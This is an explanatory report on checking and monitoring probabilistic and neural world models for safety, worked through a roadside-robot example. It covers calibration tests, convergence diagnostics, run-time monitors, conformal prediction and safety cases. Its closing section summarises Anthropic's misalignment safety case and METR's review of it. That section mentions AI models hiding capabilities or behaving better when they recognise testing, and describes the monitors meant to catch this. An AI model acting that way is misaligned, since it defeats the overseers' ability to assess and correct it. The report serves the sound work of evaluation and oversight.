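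If a programmer typed 1 instead of 2 for the spread of car speeds in the inference program, the posterior would be half as wide as it should be, and the original speed would too often lie near or beyond its edges. The histogram would be U-shaped, with about 260 in each of the first and last bars and about 50 in each of the middle ones. A hump in the middle would mean the posterior was too wide, and a slope would mean it was biased.

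The test can also expose a missed mode, a separate peak of the posterior that the program never finds. In the earlier radar example, the sampler missed the possibility that a faint echo came from a fast car, which had a 5% probability. If every simulated echo were that ambiguous, the true speed would lie above all the draws in an extra 50 runs out of 1,000, and the last bar would hold about 145 runs. Talts and colleagues found in experiments that an automatic variational method in Stan greatly underestimated the slope in a simple linear regression.

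Once the programmer corrects the typing error, the robot's histogram is flat and the model passes, even though it is still wrong about fast drivers. The test uses only cars simulated from the model, which has no such drivers, so the program is never tested on them. The histogram would also be flat if the programmer had typed 1 in both the simulator and the inference program. Talts and colleagues state that the method checks only the computation and cannot show whether the model is rich enough to capture the truth.

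Even as a check on computation, the original version can miss a large error. A program that ignored the 400 cars and returned the prior would pass, because the original speed also comes from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) solves this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data. It particularly recommends the likelihood, which is higher for posterior draws that fit the simulated cars better.

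The histogram also averages over everything the prior allows, so errors in a small region can disappear or cancel out. Säilynoja and colleagues tested two ways of programming the same model, which had 50 groups of five observations, and found no problem with either after 500 repetitions. When they started the simulations from the posterior for a particular dataset instead of from the prior, they found that each version was miscalibrated on one of two datasets. The sampler's warnings had also indicated a problem, but not the direction or size of the error.

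The variant that starts from the posterior can also be faster. For the hare and lynx model, 500 repetitions took 2.5 hours, while 250 repetitions of the ordinary test took 6.5 hours.

### Convergence of Markov chains

An assessor can check a Markov chain sampler by running several chains from different starting points and comparing their results. The usual measure is R-hat, which for long chains is approximately

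R-hat = √( (variance within chains + variance of the chains' averages) / variance within chains )

If all the chains explore the same distribution, their averages are nearly equal and R-hat is close to 1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains and an R-hat below 1.01, which is stricter than the traditional limit of 1.1. They also recommend that the draws carry as much information as more than 400 independent draws would.

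After 400 cars, the robot's posterior for the average speed has a standard deviation of 0.1. If one chain out of four settled 0.3 too high, R-hat would be about 1.7. (The standard calculation cuts each chain in half and compares the halves, which also reveals chains that are still drifting.)

Older versions of R-hat could miss a chain that had the right average but explored too narrow a range. Vehtari and colleagues correct this by replacing the draws with their ranks and also comparing how far the draws lie from the centre. They recommend separate checks for extreme quantiles. These checks matter for any estimate of a rare harm, because a sampler can cover the middle of a distribution long before it has explored the tails.

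R-hat cannot reveal a mode that every chain misses. In the radar example, four chains that all started near zero would agree perfectly despite missing a mode. The robot's speed model has a single peak, so its chains have no other mode to miss, but their agreement gives no information about the drivers the model leaves out.

### Pareto k-hat

Variational inference has no chains to compare. The assessor can instead take draws from the approximation and compute their importance-sampling weights, also called importance ratios. If the approximation is too narrow, a few draws get enormous ratios. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest ratios, for example the top 300 out of 10,000. Its shape parameter, k-hat, measures how heavy their tail is:

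| k-hat | Reweighted estimates |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Reliable; the ratios have a finite variance |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Usable, but they converge more slowly |
| 0.7 to 1 | Unreliable at practical sample sizes |
| Above 1 | Possibly very biased; the ratios don't even have a finite average |

*Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives the current threshold for k-hat as the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), where S is the number of draws. With 1,000 draws, k-hat must be below 0.67 to pass.

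When the posterior and the approximation are both normal with the same centre, and the approximation is narrower, the true value of k is

k = 1 − (variance of approximation / variance of posterior)

For the robot's average speed, an approximation half as wide as the posterior has a k of 0.75 and fails. One that is 60% as wide has a k of 0.64 and passes, although its 95% interval contains only 76% of the posterior. A pass means that reweighting the draws should correct this kind of error, but the approximation may still be poor without reweighting. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) likewise uses k-hat only to judge the reweighting. The earlier mean-field example, which put the probability of danger 400 million times too low, has a k of 0.9 and clearly fails.

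In the radar example, k-hat gives a false pass because no draw from an approximation centred on zero reaches the second peak. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a false pass is unlikely for a network trained to cover the whole posterior, since a network that missed a peak would probably also do badly elsewhere and produce uneven weights. This gives some reason to trust neural proposals, but does not rule out a false pass.

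*Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) recommends using both k-hat, to check the approximation for one dataset, and simulation-based calibration, to check its average performance over many.

### Posterior predictive checks

Unlike the tests so far, a posterior predictive check uses real traffic to judge the model. The assessor fits the model to real data, simulates new datasets from the posterior, and uses a statistic, such as the average or the maximum, to check whether the real data would look unusual among them. The model might fail the check if at most 1% of the simulated datasets have a value as extreme as the real one.

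Suppose the assessor records 400 cars, and one of them is travelling at 28 metres per second. The other 399 have an average of 14 and the spread that the model expects. The results depend on the statistic:

| Statistic | Real data | Typical simulated data | Share of simulated datasets at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 14.04 | 14.03 | About half |
| Standard deviation | 2.12 | 2.00 | About 5% |
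| Fastest car | 28 | 20 | Less than one in a billion |

The model passes the tests on the average and the standard deviation but fails the test on the fastest car. An assessor who looked only at averages would approve a model that was wrong about fast cars, the one thing that makes crossing dangerous. Even the test on the fastest car can miss this error, since there is a 45% chance that a sample of 400 cars includes no driver from the fast group.

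These checks are also lenient because they test the model on the same data used to fit it. Tesso and Vehtari (2026) explain in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* that even when the model is correct, the *p*-values tend to cluster near 0.5 instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 1. A *p*-value of 0.05 may therefore be stronger evidence of a fault than it seems.

### Calibration and coverage on held-out data

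The assessor can avoid using the data twice by testing predictions on cars that were not used to fit the model. For each car, the assessor calculates the probability the model gave to a speed lower than the one observed. If the model is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

When data are scarce, the assessor can leave out one car at a time and predict it from the rest. Tesso and Vehtari prove that the resulting values are not independent, because the predictions are based on nearly the same data. Standard tests that assume independence therefore reject wrong models too rarely. Tesso and Vehtari propose tests that allow for the dependence and detect more faults.

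Coverage is a simpler test. The robot's 95% interval for the next car's speed runs from about 10.1 to 17.9 metres per second. With the fast drivers included, it contains 94.8% of cars. Among 1,000 new cars, about 948 would fall inside the interval instead of 950, a difference far too small to notice.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing the tail directly. The assessor chooses a high threshold, then checks whether values exceed it as often as predicted and whether those that do exceed it by the predicted amounts. Among 10,000 cars, the robot's model predicts that 0.003 will exceed 24 metres per second, but about 20 would.

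Allen and colleagues applied the test to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They compared two methods of correcting the forecasts, which differed mainly in the shape of the assumed distribution. The two methods scored within about 1% of each other on a standard measure of accuracy, but the one that scored slightly better gave much too low a probability to extreme rain. An assessor who chose by average accuracy would therefore have picked the method that was worse at predicting extreme rain.

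The same problem affects every proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that, for any such rule, some forecast with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true distribution. Allen and colleagues show that combining several rules doesn't help. Their own test needs enough extreme events to count, so an assessor has to balance a high threshold for "extreme" against a useful sample size.

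### How many faults do these tests catch?

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured detection rates on 200 faulty probabilistic programs. Each ran without errors but contained one of 14 types of statistical mistake, such as a missing variable or a tail that was too light.

| Test | Faulty programs caught | Correct programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests (the program runs and gives output of the right form) | 0% | 0% |
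| Simulation-based calibration | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics, including R-hat | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Predictive density on held-out data | 59% | 0% |
| First four combined | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus a comparison with a library of standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and held-out density | 88% | 2% |

Simulation-based calibration flagged faulty programs no more often than correct ones, as expected of a test that never uses real data. Achieving the rates of 59% and 88% requires a correct program for comparison, which an assessor would rarely have. Without one, the realistic range is 62% to 78%. The programs tested were small, classical models.

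The held-out test flagged a program if its average log score was more than 0.15 below that of the correct program. Leaving out the fast drivers lowers the average log score of the robot's model by only about 0.035, so the model would pass. A threshold that works well for general statistical mistakes can be much too loose to catch the omission of a rare hazard.

Xu and colleagues also asked nine language models to write programs from scratch. Between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o-mini) of the programs that ran were misspecified, and unit tests caught none of these. Newer models may do better. In a separate experiment, language models repaired 46% of faulty programs when given the statistical diagnostics, 36% when given no feedback, and 27% when told that all unit tests had passed.

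### Sensitivity to the prior and to omitted variables

An assessor can also change an assumption and see whether the conclusion changes. The assessor could reasonably require the system to make the same decision under every assumption that informed people consider plausible.

One test is to change the prior and measure how far the estimate moves. If the prior for the robot's average speed were centred on 20 metres per second instead of 14, the estimate would move by 1.5 metres per second after three cars, but by only 0.015 after 400. However, this test leaves the assumed shape of the distribution unchanged.

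Changing the shape reveals more. Suppose the 400 cars happen to include no fast driver, so the original model passes even the check on the fastest car. The assessor tries a second model, in which one driver in 500 averages 28 metres per second. The data are 0.45 times as probable under this model as under the original, which is hardly any evidence against the second model. Yet the chance of a dangerously fast car is about 7,000 times as high under the second model. The assessor has learned, without seeing a fast car, that the safety figure depends on an assumption that the data can neither confirm nor rule out. This test works only if somebody thinks to include fast drivers in the second model.

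The assessor can look for an omitted variable by splitting the held-out data on anything that might matter. Suppose the traffic has no fast group but averages 13 metres per second by day and 15 at night, with equal numbers of cars in each period and an overall spread of 2. The model predicts that 2.5% of cars will exceed 17.9 metres per second, and 2.4% do. But the share is 0.2% by day and 4.6% at night, so the model overestimates it by day and underestimates it at night. Allen and colleagues recommend the same kind of split for extreme events.

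Splitting the data works only for variables that somebody recorded and that varied during the test. For example, if there was no fog while the assessor collected data, splitting the data can't show the effect of fog.

Checking a model's predictions against recordings also cannot show whether its causal structure is correct. Xu and colleagues point out that two programs can make identical predictions but have different causal structures. For example, recordings might show that cars pass more slowly when the robot's lights are on. The lights may slow drivers down, or rain may cause both. Models of either kind can fit the recordings equally well, but turning on the lights makes crossing safer only if the lights themselves slow drivers down. The designers could find out by switching the lights on and off at random.

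### Tests for amortised inference

Amortised inference can go badly wrong on data unlike the simulations it was trained on. *BayesFlow 2* warns that the network's output may then not correspond to any Bayesian update, whereas a Markov chain sampler that works properly still computes the posterior of the model it is given, even if that model is wrong.

Amortised inference makes simulation-based calibration quick to run, since the network can process thousands of simulated datasets in seconds. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) ran the test on four neural methods, using a simulator of a falling feather. Three failed at the 1% level.

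Other recent methods look for a mismatch between the simulator and the real data:

- *BayesFlow 2* compares the network's summary of the real data with its summaries of simulated data, and flags the real data if they are atypical.
- *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) measures a similar distance and sets the alarm to a chosen rate of false positives. It can miss small amounts of contamination.
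- *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) describes a method that lets each summary of the data shift slightly, with a prior that favours no shift. A summary that shifts anyway is probably one that the simulator cannot reproduce.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) found in experiments with a related test that misspecification was easier to detect with more data and harder to detect with more unknown parameters.

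An assessor who relies on a single test could reject a model with a small error and accept one with a larger error. *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?* (2026) tested a model of diffusion whose equation left out a term. When the missing term was 1.6 times the main diffusion rate, the test detected it in 93% of runs. At 1.8 times, detection fell to 7% because the error's effects on the test statistic cancelled out. Detection was 37% at about twice the diffusion rate and returned to 100% for larger errors. A second test caught the fault in all 30 runs at the sizes where the first did badly.

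*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* recommends combining several tests. It cautions that nearly all of them are necessary but not sufficient, so a correct system should pass them, but an incorrect one may pass too. The standard checks for Markov chains have the same limitation.

### Which tests work on neural systems?

Checks of calibration, coverage and tails on held-out data need only predictions and outcomes, so they work on any system that gives probabilities, including a neural world model. If the neural model can generate simulated data, an assessor can also compare them with real data, much as in a posterior predictive check. Splitting the results by weather or time of day works equally well for explicit and neural models.

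The other tests need more structure. Simulation-based calibration needs a prior, a simulator and a program that infers the simulator's hidden values. It can test a neural network that does inference for an explicit model, but not an ordinary neural world model whose latent state has no defined true value. K-hat needs a formula for the posterior density, at least up to a constant. R-hat works on any Markov chain, including one that samples the weights of a Bayesian neural network. However, Xu and colleagues left such networks out of their main results because the sampler failed even when the model was correct. Prior predictive checks and tests that change the prior are most useful when people can judge whether the prior is plausible, which is hard when the prior is over a network's weights.

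Explicit models therefore allow more tests, but most of the additional ones check the computation. The tests that compare predictions with the world are largely available for both. The following table sets each failure against the tests:

| Failure | Tests that can reveal it | Tests that can pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong structure | Posterior predictive checks with a suitable statistic; held-out data split by condition; adding variables; experiments, if the causal direction is wrong | Simulation-based calibration, R-hat, k-hat |
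| Wrong tail | Predictive checks on extremes; tail calibration; changing the assumed shape | Simulation-based calibration, R-hat, k-hat, checks on averages, ordinary coverage |
| Missed mode | R-hat with widely separated starting points; simulation-based calibration | K-hat; R-hat if every chain misses the same mode |
| Narrow posterior | Simulation-based calibration and k-hat if the approximation is at fault; coverage on held-out data if the model is at fault | R-hat, predictive checks on averages |
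| Software fault | Simulation-based calibration; comparison with a separate program | Unit tests, R-hat; simulation-based calibration if the simulator has the same fault |
| Shifted conditions | Held-out tests on data from the new conditions; tests of whether new data resemble the simulations | Every test that uses only simulated data or data from the old conditions |

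## What can monitoring show in use, and how rare a failure can evidence rule out?

A model that passes every test before deployment can still be wrong in conditions that nobody tested, such as fog. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that an autonomous vehicle must keep checking whether the assumptions behind its approval still hold and, if they don't, work out what that means for safety. A run-time monitor checks these assumptions by comparing observations with the model that the guarantee depends on.

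### Checking a verified model as it runs

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for building such monitors automatically. Its example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose the tank can hold 100 litres and contains 95, and a controller sets the flow every 10 seconds. The verified rule allows an inflow of at most (100 − 95) / 10 = 0.5 litres per second, which cannot overfill the tank before the controller acts again.

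The proof covers a model of the tank and a controller that follows this rule. The real controller may be complicated software that nobody has verified, and the real valve may stick. ModelPlex therefore produces three checks:

- The controller monitor tests each command before it takes effect. If the software asks for 0.7 litres per second, a safe default, such as closing the inlet, replaces the command.
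- The model monitor compares successive measurements. After 10 seconds at 0.3 litres per second, the tank should contain 98 litres. If it contains 99, and the monitor allows less slack than that, the fallback takes over.
- The prediction monitor tests whether a command would be safe even if the model were slightly wrong. If the real flow may exceed the command by 0.1 litres per second, the monitor accepts 0.4 but rejects 0.45, because the tank could then reach 100.5 litres.

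Theorem-proving software derives these checks from the model and reduces them to arithmetic simple enough for a computer to do quickly while the machine runs. Mitsch and Platzer explain that watching for an overflow would be useless, because the alarm would come too late. The model monitor also reacts only after a deviation has occurred, but the tank is still safe at that moment if the prediction monitor approved the previous command.

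This guarantee requires a limit on how wrong the model can be. If a burst pipe adds 2 litres per second, the tank overflows in 2.5 seconds, before the next check. Mitsch and Platzer state that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from its model. The monitor still allows a much weaker assumption about model error, because designers only have to limit the error between one measurement and the next, rather than the error that can build up over a whole run.

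In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proof to the program the machine runs, and tested the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. The proof still depends on the physical environment behaving as modelled, which the monitors check during use.

### When the model gives only probabilities

The tank's model rules out some readings, so a single one of those readings can show that the model is wrong. A probabilistic model rarely rules anything out, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence. If an event that the model gives a probability of 1% happens once, the model may be wrong or the event may just be bad luck.

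Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 1% per observation, and its designers worry that the true figure is 3%. The monitor keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. After each observation, it multiplies the ratio by 0.03 / 0.01 = 3 if the event happened and by 0.97 / 0.99 ≈ 0.98 if it didn't. If the model is right, the average ratio stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Operators can therefore check the ratio after every observation and stop the system if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm however long they watch.

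If the true probability is 3%, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.03 × ln(3) + 0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per observation. Since ln(20) ≈ 3.0, the alarm takes about 230 observations, or somewhat more because the ratio usually jumps past 20. Rarer events take much longer:

| Model's probability | True probability | Observations before the alarm | Events by then |
|---|---|---|---|
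| 1% | 3% | About 230 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | About 2,300 | 7 |
| One in a million | Three in a million | About 2.3 million | 7 |

If the event is a collision, this monitor typically needs about seven collisions to raise the alarm, and it cannot raise it before the third. A useful monitor therefore has to track something that happens more often than the harm.

The roadside robot could monitor its sensor by counting alarms. Suppose it takes two readings on every approach and crosses if both are silent. Fog cuts the sensor's detection rate from 90% to 50%, which also makes alarms less frequent. A test designed to detect this change would need about 100 approaches, over which the expected number of collisions is 0.5. Someone who anticipated fog could do better by putting a reflective post across the road and checking whether the sensor detects it. If the sensor detects the post 99% of the time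 in clear air and 50% of the time in fog, a test started when the fog arrives needs only about two readings.

Designers must also choose how large an error to look for. If the test is designed for a rate of 3%, it needs about 1,500 observations to detect a true rate of 2%. If the true rate is 1.5%, the ratio tends to fall, so the alarm may never sound. Averaging the ratios for several possible rates avoids this problem and keeps the limit on false alarms, but it is slower than a test designed for the true rate.

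A long period in which the model is right can also delay the alarm. After 1,000 observations in such a period, the ratio is typically about one in 10,000. If the event's probability then rises to 3%, the alarm takes about 930 observations instead of 230. Restarting the ratio at regular intervals prevents the delay, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

### Correcting a wrong model during use

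Conformal prediction bounds a model's error without assuming that the model is right. Suppose the robot predicts when each approaching car will reach it, and an assessor records the errors for 99 cars. If the next car is exchangeable with those 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cars is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Its error therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. If that was 0.8 seconds, the robot can allow 0.8 seconds either side of its prediction. With a less accurate model, the margin would be wider, but the 95% chance would still hold.

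The method still needs records of at least 999,999 cars to guarantee a margin that fails at most once in a million times. The guarantee is an average over all cars, so the margin could be reliable by day and fail often at night. If the records come from clear weather, the guarantee doesn't cover a car in fog, because that car is not exchangeable with the recorded ones.

Adaptive conformal inference handles changing conditions by widening the margin after each miss and narrowing it after each success. Over time, the share of misses approaches the chosen target, whatever the data. With a target of 20% and a typical step size, the share is within 17 percentage points of the target after 100 observations and within 1.7 points after 1,000. The guarantee doesn't limit when the misses occur, so they could all fall at the most dangerous moments.

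*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses this technique to correct a neural world model while a robot is moving. A safety filter takes over when the model predicts that the main controller's next action would bring the robot too close to a state where failure is unavoidable. If the model's predictions are too optimistic, the filter acts too late. At each step, the system therefore measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one a neural network infers from the new observation. Adaptive conformal inference converts the recorded distances into a radius around the next prediction. The filter uses the worst safety score it can find within that radius, so it intervenes earlier as the model's errors grow.

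In one simulation, a slippery patch made a car move 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Three earlier filters let the car crash. One of them relied on disagreement between several trained predictors, but the predictors all made the same mistake and so hardly disagreed. The new filter detected the error and steered the car away.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The new filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When Cao and Bansal delayed the observations or changed the model's time step, the filter based on disagreement had fewer failures than the new one, but it often stalled the arm. The new filter completed more tasks than any other.

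They also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The trials replayed recorded attempts, half of which had failed, to test whether each filter would intervene in time. In familiar conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed attempts. When the observations were ten steps old, the best of the earlier filters rescued half as many as the new one. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, twice as long as the others but fast enough for an arm that moves 15 times a second.

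The results are encouraging, but the theorem behind the method guarantees little. With the settings for the real arm, it guarantees, with at least 75% probability, that the model's error exceeds the radius in no more than 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. It does not limit how often the robot fails, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method provides no formal safety guarantee. The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may be false because the filter's interventions change what happens. And if the network that interprets the observations misses a hazard, the measured error may stay small.

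### How rare a failure can testing rule out?

Suppose the robot makes *n* independent crossings without a collision. If the true risk per crossing is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a clean record rules out any higher risk with 95% confidence:

| Claimed risk per crossing | Clean crossings needed | Time at 100 crossings a day |
|---|---|---|
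| Below one in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| Below one in a million | 3 million | 82 years |
| Below one in a billion | 3 billion | 82,000 years |

A single collision would raise the requirement for the second row from 3 million crossings to about 4.7 million. A fleet of 1,000 robots could make 3 million crossings in a month, but the result would apply only to that month's conditions and that version of the software. A record from a sunny month would provide no evidence about fog.

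The software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set out these limits in 1993, when engineers were considering claims as strong as one failure in a billion hours for aircraft software. They also used Bayes' rule to show that someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a system run for a year without failing can give it only about even odds of running another year without failing. A much stronger conclusion has to come from the prior, meaning reasons to trust the design.

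An explicit model can help support claims about rare failures with fewer trials by letting engineers test a system's parts separately. Suppose a collision requires two different sensors to miss the same car. It takes 3,000 trials without a miss to show that one sensor misses fewer than one car in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, 6,000 such trials in total support a claim that both miss fewer than one car in a million, while testing them together would take 3 million. If they don't fail independently, for example because fog blinds both at once, the true rate could be close to one in 1,000.

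Doubt about the model therefore limits how strong a claim can be. Suppose the model's estimate of the risk is one in a billion, but an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the risk is really one in 100,000. The assessor's overall estimate is then about 0.01 × 0.00001, or one in 10 million, which is 100 times the model's figure. To claim even two in a billion, the assessor would need to be 99.99% sure of the model. Testing at a practical scale cannot provide that confidence, because 10,000 crossings would probably be free of collisions even if the risk were one in 100,000.

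### A safety case for an explicit model

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the roadside robot, the claim might be that crossing this road in clear weather after two silent readings carries a collision risk below one in 1,000.

The model's own estimate is about one in 4,000, which leaves some room for error. The claim would still hold if cars came on 15% of approaches instead of 10%, and the sensor detected only 85% of them instead of 90%. The risk would then be about one in 1,100. The designers can therefore base the case on these looser limits, which are easier to support:

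| Assumption | Evidence before use | Monitor during use |
|---|---|---|
| Cars come on at most 15% of approaches | 20 cars on 200 approaches | Sequential test on how often the sensor gives an alarm |
| The sensor detects at least 85% of cars | 180 detections of 200 known cars | Readings from the reflective post |
| The two readings fail independently | Paired readings of the known cars | Repeated failures to detect the post |
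| A car hits the robot in at most 20% of the cases where the robot crosses in front of it | Trials with a dummy robot | Count of near misses |
| The robot is safe at the kerb | Inspection of the site | Camera facing the pavement |

If the true figure in either of the first two rows were at its limit, we would see evidence this good less than 5% of the time. Whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the robot falls back to staying at the kerb and calling an operator. The table includes the last row because this fallback is useful only if it is safe.

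The designers can also use the model to find which assumptions matter most. If mud on the lens made both readings fail together, the second reading would add nothing and the risk would be about one in 180, even if the assumptions about how common cars are and how often the sensor detects them were correct. The designers should therefore put much of their effort into testing for shared causes of failure.

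A neural world model can have a safety case too, but its assumptions are harder to list. Wang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises. They add that when a model evaluates another system, its results are useful evidence only if the two are sufficiently independent. For the robot, a simulated crossing based on the same traffic model would add little evidence beyond the table.

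No table of this kind can show that it is complete. The robot's case doesn't mention cyclists, who may be too small for the sensor to detect, and none of the monitors would register the change if cyclists started using the road.

### A current case for neural systems

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a safety case for some of the company's AI models. It considers whether misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, could lead to catastrophic harm. Anthropic bases its argument on eight claims. They include claims that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some other kinds of misalignment. Another claim is that the company has considered enough threats. The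 robot's case also depends on this assumption of completeness.

Anthropic states these claims in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", whereas the robot's case uses numbers. It supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and a direct assessment of their alignment. The combined strength of this evidence depends on whether the four kinds could fail for the same reason. For example, models may recognise when developers are testing them and behave better as a result, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case.

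The company also monitors its models in use. Some of its systems review records of the models' work afterwards, while others restrict what the models can do or block certain actions. Reviewing records can reveal a problem in time to correct reversible harm, but only blocking can prevent irreversible harm. Unlike a ModelPlex monitor, none of these systems has a proof that the situation is safe as long as the monitor raises no alarm.

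METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

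Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but they say Anthropic made no redactions and their conclusions did not change during the publication process.

Their doubt about whether the methods would detect a higher risk applies to any safety case. Assessors can calculate this for the robot's sensor, which would pass the test less than 5% of the time if it detected only 85% of cars. Nobody can yet calculate how often a misaligned model would pass Anthropic's assessments. An explicit world model would not provide that number either, although it could support checks on what the AI model does in areas that people know how to model. An argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, so assessors have to repeat it for each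 new release.
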